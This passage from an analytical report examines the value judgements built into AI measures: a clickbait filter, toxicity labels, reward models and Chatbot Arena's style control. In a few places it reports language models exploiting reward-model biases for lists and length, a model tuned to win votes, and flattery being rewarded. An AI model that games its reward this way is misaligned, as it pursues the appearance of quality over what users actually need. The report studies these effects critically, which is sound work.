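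Gururangan and colleagues therefore compared the filter's scores with other standards of quality. They found no significant difference between its scores for about 9,900 articles from news sites with a good record for accuracy and about 7,700 from sites with a poor one. Across 12,100 essays from an English-language test, its scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' marks. The scores depended far more on the essay question, and were exceptionally high for essays about whether advertisements make products seem better than they are. The filter also rated Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays lower than fan fiction.

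These results are harder to explain as good judgement of writing. They show that "high-quality" here meant similar to the approved sources, not necessarily accurate, well argued or beautiful. OpenAI might reply that it needed text that would produce a capable model. That is a reasonable aim, but it would need separate evidence that the filter helps achieve it, and Gururangan and colleagues cite a 2021 finding that heavy use of such a filter made a model perform worse.

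The filter carried the judgements of Wikipedia's editors, book publishers and Reddit's users, who had all made choices for their own purposes, and of OpenAI, which turned those choices into a measure of quality. Reddit's users, 71% of whom were men in 2016, were recommending links to one another and had no reason to think they were deciding how much a rural student's article was worth.

### Beliefs behind "toxic" labels

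When people label each item themselves, researchers can ask them about their beliefs and check whether these predict the labels. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) did this for "toxic" language. In one study, 641 Americans rated how offensive and how racist the same 15 posts were. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five were in African American English, and five contained swearing but no insult to any group. The raters also answered questions about free speech, tradition, racism and other matters.

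Raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs found the prejudiced posts less racist (a correlation of −0.57). Squaring this correlation shows that beliefs accounted for about a third of the variation between raters. People who thought hate speech does serious harm gave higher ratings (0.53), and people who thought offensive speech should be free gave lower ones (−0.47). People with more traditional values found swearing more offensive (0.25).

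The raters' labels varied with their beliefs about racism, so the average label depends on which people the researchers recruit. Random carelessness would not produce this pattern, because accidental errors would be unrelated to those beliefs.

Raters' beliefs mattered more for some ratings than for others. For posts in African American English, the correlation between racist beliefs and ratings of racism was only 0.09. Black and white raters also did not differ significantly in how offensive they found these posts, though the researchers had expected a difference. A company could therefore recruit raters of several races and still miss the differences in belief that affected the labels most.

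In a second study, which was more like ordinary labelling work, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six raters for each post. Conservative raters found posts in African American English more offensive and more racist than liberal raters did. Raters with more racist beliefs again found prejudiced posts less racist.

Sap and colleagues then tested whose ratings were most like those of Perspective API, a widely used commercial program that scores toxicity. On prejudiced posts, its scores had a correlation of 0.29 with the racism ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs, and 0.17 with those of people who scored low. The difference falls just short of statistical significance, and the researchers call the analysis a pilot. The evidence was stronger for posts in African American English, where the program's scores were closer to the ratings of people who believe there is one correct way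 to use English.

The researchers gave the raters no definition of toxicity because they wanted the raters' own reactions. Detailed instructions might have made the answers more consistent, but Sap and colleagues point out that some earlier datasets used detailed definitions and still contained labels biased against African American English. Instructions can make raters agree with whoever wrote them, but the people whose posts the program will classify may disagree with both the raters and the writers of the instructions.

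Beliefs may not affect clickbait labels as strongly as they affect toxicity labels. Racism divides people morally and politically, while many disagreements about headlines may arise because raters understand the word "clickbait" differently or are bored with the task. Researchers could test this as the toxicity studies did, by measuring what raters value and checking whether it predicts their labels.

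### How to tell poor detectors from differing values

Molina and colleagues could not separate the possible causes of disagreement, because their four detectors differed in both training data and design. Some programs are too crude, which is a technical failure rather than a difference of values. For example, a detector that counts words but ignores their order and punctuation must treat "Want to Hear Biden and Harris Plans for Next Year?" and "Biden and Harris Want to Hear Plans for Next Year" as the same headline.

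A better study would start with people. Several hundred readers and a company's own annotators could label the same headlines twice, a few weeks apart, so that the researchers could measure how often people contradict themselves. Suppose that a person with a settled view of each headline presses the wrong button 5% of the time. The person's two answers will match on 0.95² + 0.05², or about 90%, of headlines, and so will the answers of two people who hold the same views. If different people match on only 70%, accidents can't explain the gap. Let *s* be the share of headlines on which two people really hold the same view:

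0.905s + 0.095(1 − s) = 0.70

This gives *s* = 0.75, so the two would truly disagree about a quarter of the headlines.

Participants might still disagree only about what "clickbait" means. The researchers should therefore have everyone read the articles and answer three questions: whether the headline left out or exaggerated anything, whether the article delivered what the headline promised, and whether the article was worth opening. They should also ask what participants look for when they read, such as accuracy, amusement or practical help. Before the second round, the researchers could give half the participants the same definition of clickbait.

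Finally, the researchers could train several kinds of program on each group's labels and test them all on new headlines. They could then estimate how much disagreement comes from the programs by comparing different kinds trained on the same labels, and how much comes from the people by comparing programs of the same kind trained on different groups' labels.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
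| People contradict themselves about as often as they contradict one another | Careless or uncertain labelling |
| People are consistent, and a common definition removes most disagreement | Different meanings of "clickbait" |
| People agree about the headline and what the article delivered, but what they look for in reading predicts whether they think it was worth opening | Differing values |
| Programs trained on the same labels disagree about new headlines | Poor detectors |

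More than one of these could be true, and each calls for a different remedy. More data or a better program may improve a poor detector. But suppose annotators and readers agree that an article lists seven real signs of a stroke. The annotators say it was not worth opening, while readers with elderly parents say it was. A more accurate detector would then only reproduce the annotators' opinion more reliably.

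## Is a liking for lists a preference or a bias? Evidence from language models

A developer might hope to avoid arguments about definitions by learning the objective from people's choices instead. Companies that train language models do this on a large scale. The people choosing tend to favour long answers and, to a lesser extent, answers with lists. Developers must then decide whether to treat this tendency as something people want or as an error in the data.

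### How choices become an objective

Training starts with pairs of answers to the same question. Suppose someone asks how to recognise a stroke, and a rater sees one answer in paragraphs and another as a list of seven signs. The rater picks the better answer and doesn't have to say what "better" means. From many such choices, developers train a *reward model*, a program that gives any answer a score. They usually assume the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

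P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the same noisy-rationality model predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible.

The developers then train the language model. It produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely, usually with a penalty if the language model changes too much. The reward model's score is now the objective because raters couldn't read millions of answers.

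If raters pick the list in 60% of pairs, the reward model will probably learn to score lists higher whatever the raters' reasons, even though nobody wrote a rule favouring lists. Some raters may find a list easier to use, and others may take it as a sign of care. Training can then add bullet points to a reply about bereavement as readily as to one about strokes. The developers can keep or remove that tendency, but the votes don't show which they should do.

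### The terms that Chatbot Arena added

The best-documented attempt to take out the liking for lists comes from the website Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena). Visitors ask a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. By 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) had collected 9.2 million votes on 427 models for its text ranking. It ranks the models using the same Bradley–Terry formula, but with one score for each model instead of one for each answer.

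In August 2024 the ranking looked wrong to many people, who wondered why the small model GPT-4o mini was so high and Claude so low. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the research group that ran the site, proposed "style control", which adds four terms to the formula:

log-odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B + γ₁(length) + γ₂(lists) + γ₃(headings) + γ₄(bold text)

Each style term divides the difference between the two answers' counts by their total. An answer of 40 tokens (words or pieces of words) against one of 20 gives 20/60, or 0.33, while 520 against 500 gives only 0.02. LMSYS then normalised these figures to make the coefficients, the γs, comparable. It estimated the strengths and the coefficients together from the same votes.

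| Terms in the formula | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

With all four terms in the regression, one extra unit of length multiplies the odds of winning by exp(0.249), or 1.28, which would raise an evenly matched model's chance of winning from 50% to 56%. One extra unit of lists would raise it only to 51%. But when LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists was more than three times as large, presumably because answers with lists also tend to be long. So even the factual question of how much voters like lists has different answers depending on whether the analyst counts length separately.

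The choice of terms also affects the ranking. These are overall ranks from the same set of votes:

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (May 2024) | 10 | 8 | 13 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro's rank rises if LMSYS treats length as style and controls for it, falls if it does this for formatting instead, and stays the same if it does this for both. LMSYS wrote in its summary that Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but with both controls the model's overall rank did not change, while its rank on the hard questions rose from fourth to third.

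### How two models change places

An example with invented numbers shows what the list term does. Model L usually answers in lists, model P always answers in paragraphs, and their answers are compared 1,000 times.

| | L wins | P wins |
|---|---|---|
| L used a list (800 votes) | 480 | 320 |
| L used paragraphs (200 votes) | 90 | 110 |
| All votes | 570 | 430 |

The ordinary formula sees only the last row. L wins 57% of the time, so its strength is ln(570/430), or 0.28, above P's.

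We can now add a list term that equals 1 when L used a list and 0 when it didn't. In the second row the term is 0, so the difference in strength equals the log-odds, ln(90/110), or −0.20, in P's favour. In the first row the log-odds are ln(480/320), or 0.41, so the coefficient for lists must be 0.61. L led only when it used lists, and ranking by strength alone puts it below P.

This removal assumes that none of what L gained with its lists reflected better answers. That could be false in two ways. L might use lists mainly for practical questions, which it answers well, and the list term would then include the effect of good content. Or the lists themselves might improve the answers by helping a frightened reader find the right sign quickly.

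LMSYS calls such features confounders. In statistics, a confounder is normally something outside the cause being studied that also affects the result, as age might in a comparison of two hospitals. A list is different because the model itself produced it. Subtracting its effect makes sense only if one has already decided that formatting isn't part of a model's strength, and LMSYS more or less concedes this: "The definition of a confounder is to some extent up to our interpretation."

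Two real models from 2024 show the same pattern. In its late 2026 text ranking without style control, Arena gave GPT-4o mini 1286 points and Claude 3 Opus 1262. In the standard ranking a few weeks later, it gave Opus 1322 and GPT-4o mini 1318. Neither model received any new votes in between. A 24-point lead means winning about 53% of the time, and a 4-point lead is within the margin of error, so it is fairer to say that GPT-4o mini lost a clear lead than that Opus gained one.

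The difference can be larger for current models. MiMo-V2.6-Pro, from the Chinese company Xiaomi, was 11th without style control and 31st in the standard ranking. Newly added models account for some of those twenty places, and MiMo-V2.6-Pro had only about 4,000 votes, but a buyer would still get a rather different impression of it from each table.

### Whether style control is now the default

Arena's default text ranking almost certainly controls for style. The scores on Arena's front page match the standard table, and the ranking without style control is a separate view. In August 2025, Arena also announced in its *Leaderboard Changelog* that the web search ranking would default to "ordinary Bradley-Terry" because style affected votes differently there. It would probably not have needed to announce this if its other rankings already worked that way.

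Anyone who looks up the best model for everyday chat on Arena will therefore see a ranking adjusted to remove the effect of voters' liking for long and formatted answers. Arena publishes rankings with and without this adjustment for text, images, search and documents, and LMArena released the code, so people who disagree with the adjustment can undo it. Outsiders can't do the same with the clickbait classifier at Seznam.cz.

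Arena has since added terms for other factors, and some are easier to defend than others. In May 2026 it began counting votes from a new kind of comparison, in which voters favoured the answer on the left, and it added a term to cancel this out. Nobody wants an answer because it is on the left, so this term corrects a bias without removing a real preference.

The same update removed an advantage that models had when a model from the same company had written the earlier part of the conversation. LMArena (2025) had found that Google's Gemini models held up better in long conversations when the earlier answers also came from Gemini models. This case is less clear because, if the advantage reflects better answers, it distorts a ranking of single models but benefits a customer who uses one company's models all day. Scale AI's rival ranking also controls for loading time, which many customers would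 pay to reduce, according to its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025).

Tone is even harder to classify as a preference or a bias. Arena tested a version that also removed the effects of emoji and of tone, which a language model sorted into five grades from "very negative" to "very positive". Arena described the aim as isolating each model's "intrinsic quality". Very positive answers had beaten neutral ones 64% of the time. After the correction, Grok 3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose. But very negative answers had also beaten mildly negative ones, 65% of the time, which Arena attributes to some people asking a chatbot to "roast" them. If so, an insulting answer won because it did what the user asked, and correcting for tone removes some of the credit for doing so.

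### The case for calling it a bias

Researchers were already worried about length and lists in reward models. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Goyal and colleagues found that most of the improvement in reward during training came from longer answers. When they replaced the reward model with a reward for length alone, training still produced most of the same gains. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) also looked at lists, links, bold text and emoji. It showed that a reward model could be made to strongly favour a format if less than 1% of its training data favoured that format, and that language models trained against it then exploited this. Adding bullet points is easier than getting more facts right, so models tend to learn to do it first.

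People's votes can also reward answers that are bad for them. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and language models compare deliberately flawed answers. The judges rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Users who don't know the facts can't mark an answer down for getting them wrong. *Style Outweighs Substance* tested language models as judges and found that their preferences did not track separate measures of safety, knowledge and the ability to follow instructions.

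Companies also have a reason to exploit whatever wins votes. Willison (2025) quotes Arena's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that the Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". This was the experimental model that fell in the rankings when Arena controlled for tone. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) described undisclosed private testing of models on Arena and unequal access to its data, both of which let some companies fit their models to the site.

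### The case for leaving it in

People can have good reasons to like lists. Someone whose father has begun to slur his speech needs to check seven signs of a stroke in a few seconds, and a list is better for that than three paragraphs. Other users explicitly ask for a list. Style control subtracts the same amount in these cases as it does when a model puts bullet points into a condolence letter, because its formula has one coefficient for lists and does not take the request into account.

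Length raises the same difficulty. LMSYS notes that a worked explanation makes an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better. Correcting for length will therefore remove some credit for good reasoning. LMSYS can't say how much, because it only observed votes and didn't vary the answers, but it hoped to run randomised trials later.

The phrase "format bias" is also odd in *From Lists to Emojis*, because the paper counts human evaluators among the biased judges. If a reward model rates lists higher than people do, it measures their preferences inaccurately, which everyone can call an error. But a model that rates lists exactly as highly as people do is working as intended, so calling it biased means calling the people biased, and that requires a standard other than their choices.

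Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues stay closer to the first kind of error in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025). They made pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature, such as length, list-like structure or jargon, and compared reward models' choices with people's. The models and people disagreed in roughly 40% of cases. Further training on examples made for the purpose cut the average disagreement from 39.4% to 32.5%. The gain is modest but easy to justify, because the target is what people chose when the other features stayed nearly the same.

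### Three claims inside the word "bias"

People who call a liking for lists a bias may mean that lists predict which answer people choose, that lists don't help the people who choose them, or that people shouldn't want lists. People often present evidence for one of these claims as if it supported the others.

Arena's coefficients support the first claim, though only weakly for lists once the formula includes length. A direct test would check whether knowing which answer contains a list improves forecasts of new votes. To find out whether lists *cause* votes, researchers could format the same sentences about strokes as a list and as paragraphs, show people both versions in random order, and ask them to choose one. If people chose the list well over half the time, better content couldn't be the reason.

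Testing the second claim requires an experiment without a vote. Researchers would give each reader one of the two versions at random, then describe several people with sudden symptoms and ask which of them need an ambulance, immediately and again a week later. If lists make no difference, both groups should do equally well. The study would need about 1,250 readers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 70% to 75% correct, so a null result from fifty readers would mean very little. The answer might also vary with the subject, because a list suits the signs of a stroke but may hide how the causes of a war were connected.

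Suppose both experiments show that lists win 60% of the votes and that readers learn exactly as much from paragraphs. One developer concludes that people should have the format they like, since they lose nothing by it. Another concludes that the liking is a distraction and removes it. They agree about the results, but the second developer relies on a further premise, perhaps that an answer is better only if it leaves the reader better informed, which cannot be established by votes or test scores. Gorman and Armstrong relied on a similar premise when their simulated recommender counted listicles as an irrationality.

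Even the second experiment relies on such premises, because someone chose to measure correct decisions rather than enjoyment or peace of mind. Alexandrova would call its finding a mixed claim.

The developers do have one good reason to remove the reward for lists that doesn't depend on criticising anyone's taste. Training a model to produce bullet points may make its answers less accurate than they would otherwise have been. A company could test this by training two copies of a language model, one with the reward for lists and one without, and checking the facts in their answers. If the copy trained without the reward were more accurate, even users who love lists would have a reason to want the reward removed, and the company could still let them ask for lists.

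### Writing the objective down again

Some developers have moved back from learned objectives towards written ones. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues trained language models on medical and scientific questions with a separate checklist for each question. A judge, itself a language model, decides which items an answer satisfies. In the simplest version the reward is:

reward = total weight of the items satisfied / total weight of all items

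A checklist for the stroke question might give 5 points for naming the main signs, 4 for telling the reader to call an ambulance at once, and 1 for setting the signs out as a list. A complete answer in paragraphs would earn 9 points out of 10, and the same answer with the signs in a list would earn all 10. Although the list adds just a tenth of the score, it is the only point left to gain once the language model reliably satisfies the first two items, so training will push every answer to this question towards a list.

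Gunjal and colleagues got better results on a medical benchmark with checklists than with a judge that gave each answer only an overall mark. Critics can also read a checklist, object to an item and ask for its removal, which they can't do with a reward model. They can do the same with the specifications that some companies publish for their models' behaviour. But somebody still has to choose the items and weights. In this research, language models wrote most of the checklists from reference answers, so either the model that wrote the items or the one that applied them could reintroduce a liking for lists.

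Written measures can also reward the wrong thing by accident. In June 2026 Arena launched a ranking of AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, based on their behaviour as well as votes. One of its measures, "steerability", scored whether a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it. A model that made more mistakes had more chances to earn credit, and one that got everything right the first time earned none. In September Arena changed the measure to assess every turn it could judge. People could see that the old version was wrong without arguing about values, because its makers had written down what it was supposed to measure.

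## How to find the value judgement in a rule and write it down

Unlike Arena's steerability measure, a rule such as "headlines that begin with a number are clickbait" usually has no stated purpose, and the programmer who writes it may see no need for one. Other people can still work out what would have to be true for the rule to help readers, and then check whether it is. The five steps below come from published methods, but the combination is this report's own and nobody has tested it.

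### Write out the missing premise

The reasoning behind the rule has a gap in it:

1. This headline begins with a number.
2. …
3. A feed should show people less of what they would rather not have opened.
4. Therefore, the feed should show this headline less.

Anyone can check line 1, and most people would accept line 3, but line 4 doesn't follow from those two alone. Line 2 has to be something like "people who open articles with numbered headlines would rather not have opened them". Click records can't show this, for the reason Armstrong and Mindermann give.

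The premise must be more exact before anyone can test it. If hiding a useful article is again four times as bad as showing a useless one, the threshold is 80%, and line 2 becomes "more than 80% of people who open an article with a numbered headline would say the next day that they would rather not have opened it". A survey could show that this is false, but it could not settle the two value judgements now visible in the line: that a reader's opinion the next day counts for more than the wish to click, and that hiding a useful article is four times as bad as showing a useless one.

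The filter helps readers only if the premise is true, even if the programmer never believed it and only noticed that numerals predicted the labels. Another programmer might supply a different premise, such as "publishers use numbered headlines to avoid real reporting". The purpose of the rule would then be to punish publishers, and evidence about readers' regret would hardly be relevant.

### Move the feature and rank the feed again

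Engineers can run the test from the two-video example on a whole feed. They rank the feed once with the penalty for lists, treating a liking for lists as a weakness, and once without it, treating that liking as a preference. Then they record which items moved.

Suppose that a filter halves the score of every headline that begins with a number. The scores here are invented.

| Headline | Score | Rank if liking lists is a preference | Score after the penalty | Rank if liking lists is a weakness |
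|---|---|---|---|---|
| "7 Warning Signs of a Stroke" | 9 | 1 | 4.5 | 3 |
| "12 Dead in Factory Fire" | 8 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| "City Council Approves New Bus Lanes" | 7 | 3 | 7 | 1 |
| "A Spoonful of Honey Prevents Strokes" | 5 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| "40 Photos of Celebrity Kitchens" | 4 | 5 | 2 | 5 |

The programmer presumably had the photographs in mind, but they were already last and stay there. The penalty mostly lowers the stroke article and a news report, which puts the misleading honey article above both. If hardly anything had moved, the value judgement would make little practical difference to this feed and would not need much attention.

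A trained classifier may not have a separate setting for numerals. It may also detect lists by words such as "signs" and "ways", so deleting the numeral would leave most of the penalty. In that case, engineers can write a second headline for the same article, such as "How to Recognise a Stroke", and compare the two scores.

### Relabel a sample

Next, other people label the items that moved, along with some random ones for comparison. The company should change the definition and the raters separately so that it can tell which one caused a disagreement.

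The number rule flags the stroke article, the fire and the photographs. Ben Smith's definition, a headline that breaks its promise, flags only the honey article, so the two definitions agree only on the bus lanes, which neither flags. Mordecki and colleagues' definition would probably flag the stroke article and the photographs but not the fire, because the number in the fire headline is the news being reported.

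These disagreements differ in kind. Whoever wrote the number rule would probably admit that flagging the fire headline was a mistake and reword the rule. But that person and Smith could agree on every fact about the stroke headline and still disagree about whether a writer should make people click to learn the seven signs.

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) draws this distinction in general terms. People who agree on what a construct means may still argue about how to measure it, but if they understand the construct differently, they are arguing about values. The paper's main example is COMPAS, a program that scores American defendants' risk of reoffending. Critics showed that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. Its maker replied that a high-risk score meant the same probability of reoffending for both groups. Researchers then showed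 that a system like COMPAS can't meet both standards if the groups reoffend at different rates. Mathematics can't settle which standard to use, and Jacobs and Wallach object that the mathematical form of the debate hid this choice from the people it affected.

### Test the measure

Jacobs and Wallach also recommend tests that social scientists use for constructs. One is *test-retest reliability*, which means that a measure gives the same result at different times if the thing it measures hasn't changed. They describe a respected New York teacher who scored 6 out of 100 for effectiveness one year and 96 the next. The number rule always gives the same result for the same headline, but it can fail this test because editors often rewrite headlines. If "7 Warning Signs of a Stroke" becomes "The 7 Warning Signs of a Stroke", the rule stops counting the article as clickbait, even though the article's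 text hasn't changed.

A reliable measure can still measure the wrong thing. *Construct validity* is how well a measure captures what it is supposed to, and Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven kinds. They don't discuss clickbait, but the last column applies their questions to it.

| Kind of validity | Question | The number rule |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | "12 Dead in Factory Fire" counts as clickbait, which almost nobody would accept |
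| Content | Does the measure cover the construct, on a stated understanding of it, and nothing else? | It ignores the article, so it can't cover broken promises or wasted time |
| Convergent | Does it agree with other sound measures? | It should agree with careful human labels |
| Discriminant | Does it pick up something else by accident? | It picks up casualty figures and health advice |
| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that it doesn't use? | It should predict which articles readers regret opening |
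| Hypothesis | Does it support well-founded claims about the construct? | Lists should lure more readers than plain headlines, which Molina and colleagues' experiments didn't find |
| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | Hospitals lose readers, or learn to avoid numerals |

A measure's agreement with other measures can be misleading. Jacobs and Wallach point out that COMPAS would probably agree with any other program that counts arrests as crimes, because both would share that fault. The number rule may similarly agree with detectors trained on BuzzFeed's headlines.

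The paper's best illustration of discriminant validity comes from American healthcare. Some programs chose patients for extra help by predicting the cost of their care, on the assumption that the patients with the greatest needs cost the most. But Black patients had cost less than other patients with the same needs because they had less access to care, and in one program only 18% of the patients selected were Black. The harm came from treating cost as need, much as a feed may treat what people click on as what they want. It did not require anyone to hold an opinion about Black patients.

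Predictive validity is also easy to confuse with the accuracy that computer scientists report. Accuracy measures only how well a detector matches labels like those it was trained on. A test of predictive validity would compare the detector's output with something other than labels, such as whether readers regretted clicking.

Jacobs and Wallach include consequences in the list because measurements change how people understand the thing measured. Some people would leave them out, on the grounds that a thermometer doesn't become inaccurate when somebody misuses it. Either way, a company that uses the number rule has to consider the consequences, and it can't do so without deciding what it wants for its readers. *Gender Stereotype Reinforcement* (2020) works through these kinds of validity for a measure of gender bias in ranking algorithms, so the framework is practical. But according to *Measurement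 Without Validity* (2026), construct validity still gets limited attention in AI evaluation.

### Ask the readers who stand to lose

By now the company has a short list of disputed headlines, and it can afford to follow Alexandrova's advice and consult the people affected.

Readers can't say whether they would have valued an article the filter hid from them, so the company has to exempt a small random share of feeds from the penalty and question readers there. If 60 of 100 people who opened numbered articles regret it, the true share is probably between 50% and 70%. That result would make the premise false, because it required more than 80%.

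A premise can also be inadequate even when the survey doesn't contradict it. Suppose that 85 of 100 readers regret opening the stroke article because they already knew the signs, while three of the others recognise a stroke in time. That is more than 80%, but most people would keep the article in the feed. The company must then rewrite the premise, because the four-to-one ratio treated all useful articles as equally useful.

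### Principles recovered from people's choices

A reward model contains no written rule to start from, so researchers have built tools that look for the rules implicit in the choices it was trained on.

Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, look for a short list of principles, which they call a constitution. A good list lets a language model reproduce people's choices:

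find the list that maximises agreement(people's choices, the model's choices using the list), with at most *n* principles

Their method has five steps:

1. A language model reads two answers and the choice a person made, and proposes principles that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
2. A program groups principles with similar meanings.
3. It keeps one principle from each group.
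4. A language model judges which answer each principle favours, if either, and the program compares these verdicts with what people chose.
5. The program discards principles that don't help, or that are relevant to fewer than 10% of the pairs, and keeps those with the largest surplus of right verdicts over wrong ones.

The researchers reversed every choice in a set of human choices to check that the language model wasn't just reproducing its built-in preferences. When GPT-4o was given principles recovered from some of the reversed choices, its answers matched 66% of the others, compared with 27% without the principles.

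They also tested the principle "provides a numbered list format" on three collections of choices:

| Collection | Pairs to which the principle applied | Share of those in which people chose as it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 12.2% | 73.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | 45.5% | 62.3% |
| PRISM | 17.7% | 71.6% |

These figures don't separate the effect of lists from the effect of length, and they don't show that anybody followed the principle. Findeis and colleagues warn that different constitutions may explain the same choices equally well. The 10% cut-off could also exclude important principles that rarely apply. A principle about medical emergencies might apply to one conversation in a hundred and still be the most important.

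Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, find features before they consider which answers people chose. They turn each answer into a long series of numbers that represents its meaning and subtract one answer's numbers from the other's. A *sparse autoencoder*, a small neural network, then learns 32 features from which it can approximately rebuild these differences, using about four features for each pair. A language model looks at pairs in which a feature is strong and describes it in words, such as "uses emojis". Another model applies the description to 300 new pairs, and the researchers drop the feature if the results don't correlate with it significantly. Finally, they estimate how each feature affects people's choices while holding length constant:

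log-odds of choosing A = α + β × (feature) + γ × (difference in length)

The order matters because votes can only reveal preferences about things that differ between the answers being compared. If both answers about strokes are always lists, a million votes won't show whether people like lists. Developers can check whether the answers differ before they pay anyone to vote.

With length held constant, headings, lists and bold text raised an answer's chance of winning on Arena by 19 percentage points. In the Community Alignment dataset, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered an answer's chance of winning by 48 points. But people differed far more on this preference than on any other, and Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of annotators preferred paragraphs. A developer who looked only at the average would give those people lists too. When the researchers adjusted this one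 feature for each person, using up to 16 of that person's conversations, their predictions improved slightly but significantly.

The tool misses a good deal. Its features scored 0.672 at predicting annotators' choices, while an ordinary reward model scored 0.766, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On average, only about 20 of the 32 features in a collection received a description that passed the test, and the average correlation between features and descriptions was 0.33. Where annotators had explained their choices, 60% of the explanations matched at least one of the pair's four active features, while 33% matched at least one of four inactive features.

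People can also draw a wrong conclusion from a correct description. Answers that emphasised sustainability did 34 points worse in Community Alignment. Three-quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, so hostility to environmentalism seemed an unlikely cause. When the researchers read the examples, they found that sustainability had little to do with the questions. Annotators might likewise have voted against numbered lists because the questions didn't call for them.

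Movva and colleagues compared their method with Inverse Constitutional AI, using ten features from each in each of five collections. Forty-three of their 50 features significantly predicted people's choices, compared with 28 of the 50 from Inverse Constitutional AI. Inverse Constitutional AI tended to produce broader principles and missed people's preference for formatting on Arena, although Findeis and colleagues found a preference for numbered lists there when they tested that principle directly. The two methods seem to work best together.

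### Who decides which features are faults

None of these tools can determine which features a developer should remove. Findeis and colleagues manually picked out the principles that looked like biases, including a preference for numbered lists. Movva and colleagues, however, treat the choice between lists and paragraphs as a matter of taste that developers can safely adjust for each user.

In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) reach a third conclusion about something very similar. They found that one reward model favoured answers in ordered steps and answers with a friendly tone. They consider the steps a real improvement but suspect that the friendly tone is flattery. All three conclusions are reasonable, but each depends on the researchers' opinion of what makes an answer good.

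This test of explanations is stricter than the earlier ones. If a model supposedly rewards ordered steps, adding steps to the worse answer should raise that answer's score, and removing them from the better answer should lower that one's score. Depending on the models involved, 38% to 48% of the tool's explanations passed both parts, compared with 35% to 38% of those from GPT-4o without the special training.

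He and colleagues then listed six habits that the reward model seemed to favour for bad reasons, using GPT-5.5 to help filter the candidates. One is padding, which few people would defend. Another is adding precise ranges of uncertainty, which can make an answer look more careful than it is, but a patient who asks about the risk of a second stroke may badly need such a range. Training against the six habits raised the reward model's score on a test of resistance to superficial tricks from 70.2 to 78.7. The same amount of ordinary training data raised it to 76.2, so the targeted examples account for only 2.5 points of the 8.5-point gain.

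*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) calls a feature positive if it correlates with human preferences, and adds that such features often reflect "desirable behaviors". By that definition, Arena voters' preferences for lists and for answers to toxic requests would both count as positive. Movva and colleagues had to decide that the voters were wrong before they could correct the votes. They reversed up to 1,000 votes against refusals, and a reward model trained on the corrected votes scored 46% on a safety test, up from 9%, with no loss elsewhere.

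This replaces the voters' judgement with the auditors', but the auditors' judgement is published feature by feature, so anyone who values ranges of uncertainty can leave that item out and retrain the model.

An audit of the votes alone would miss values that a reward model inherits from its base model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) trained reward models from different base models, using the same source and quantity of preference data, and found that they still differed in how they scored words about achievement and words about love and friendship. The tools also rely on language models to apply their descriptions, and *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) questions whether language models used as judges would pass tests like those of Jacobs and Wallach. Having people check a sample of the verdicts would help.

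### Ways to record the judgement

In *Translating Values into Design Requirements* (2013), the philosopher Ibo van de Poel proposed a simple form of record with three levels: values at the top, norms that serve them in the middle, and specific design requirements at the bottom. Each norm or requirement exists for the sake of the item above it and makes that item more specific.

| Value | Norm | Design requirement |
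|---|---|---|
| Readers' time | Don't promote articles that people regret opening | Halve the score of headlines that begin with a number |
| Readers' health | Don't bury urgent medical advice | Never penalise warnings from health services |

Few people would object to anything in the first two columns. In the top row, the step from the norm to the requirement fails, because halving the score serves the norm only if the missing premise is true. The two requirements also call for opposite treatment of a hospital's list of stroke symptoms. Someone has to judge whether a norm is a good interpretation of a value, and van de Poel doesn't claim that norms follow from values by logic. Critics can use the record to see where someone made that judgement.

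*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) proposes a fuller document, the Reward Report, for systems that learn from feedback. Developers already publish "datasheets" about their data and "model cards" about their trained models. A Reward Report would cover what the system optimises. Developers would write it before deployment, so that regulators and others could discuss the choice in time to change it. For the number rule, the report could include the 80% premise, the headlines that moved, the definitions the company rejected, and the survey result that would make it drop the rule.

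The law requires much less. Article 27 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language in their terms and conditions. They must give the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance, and describe any options users have to change those parameters. A platform could probably comply by listing "headline quality" as a criterion. Its users would still not learn the value judgement, which is that a numeral in a headline counts as poor quality.

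### Values that companies publish with reasons

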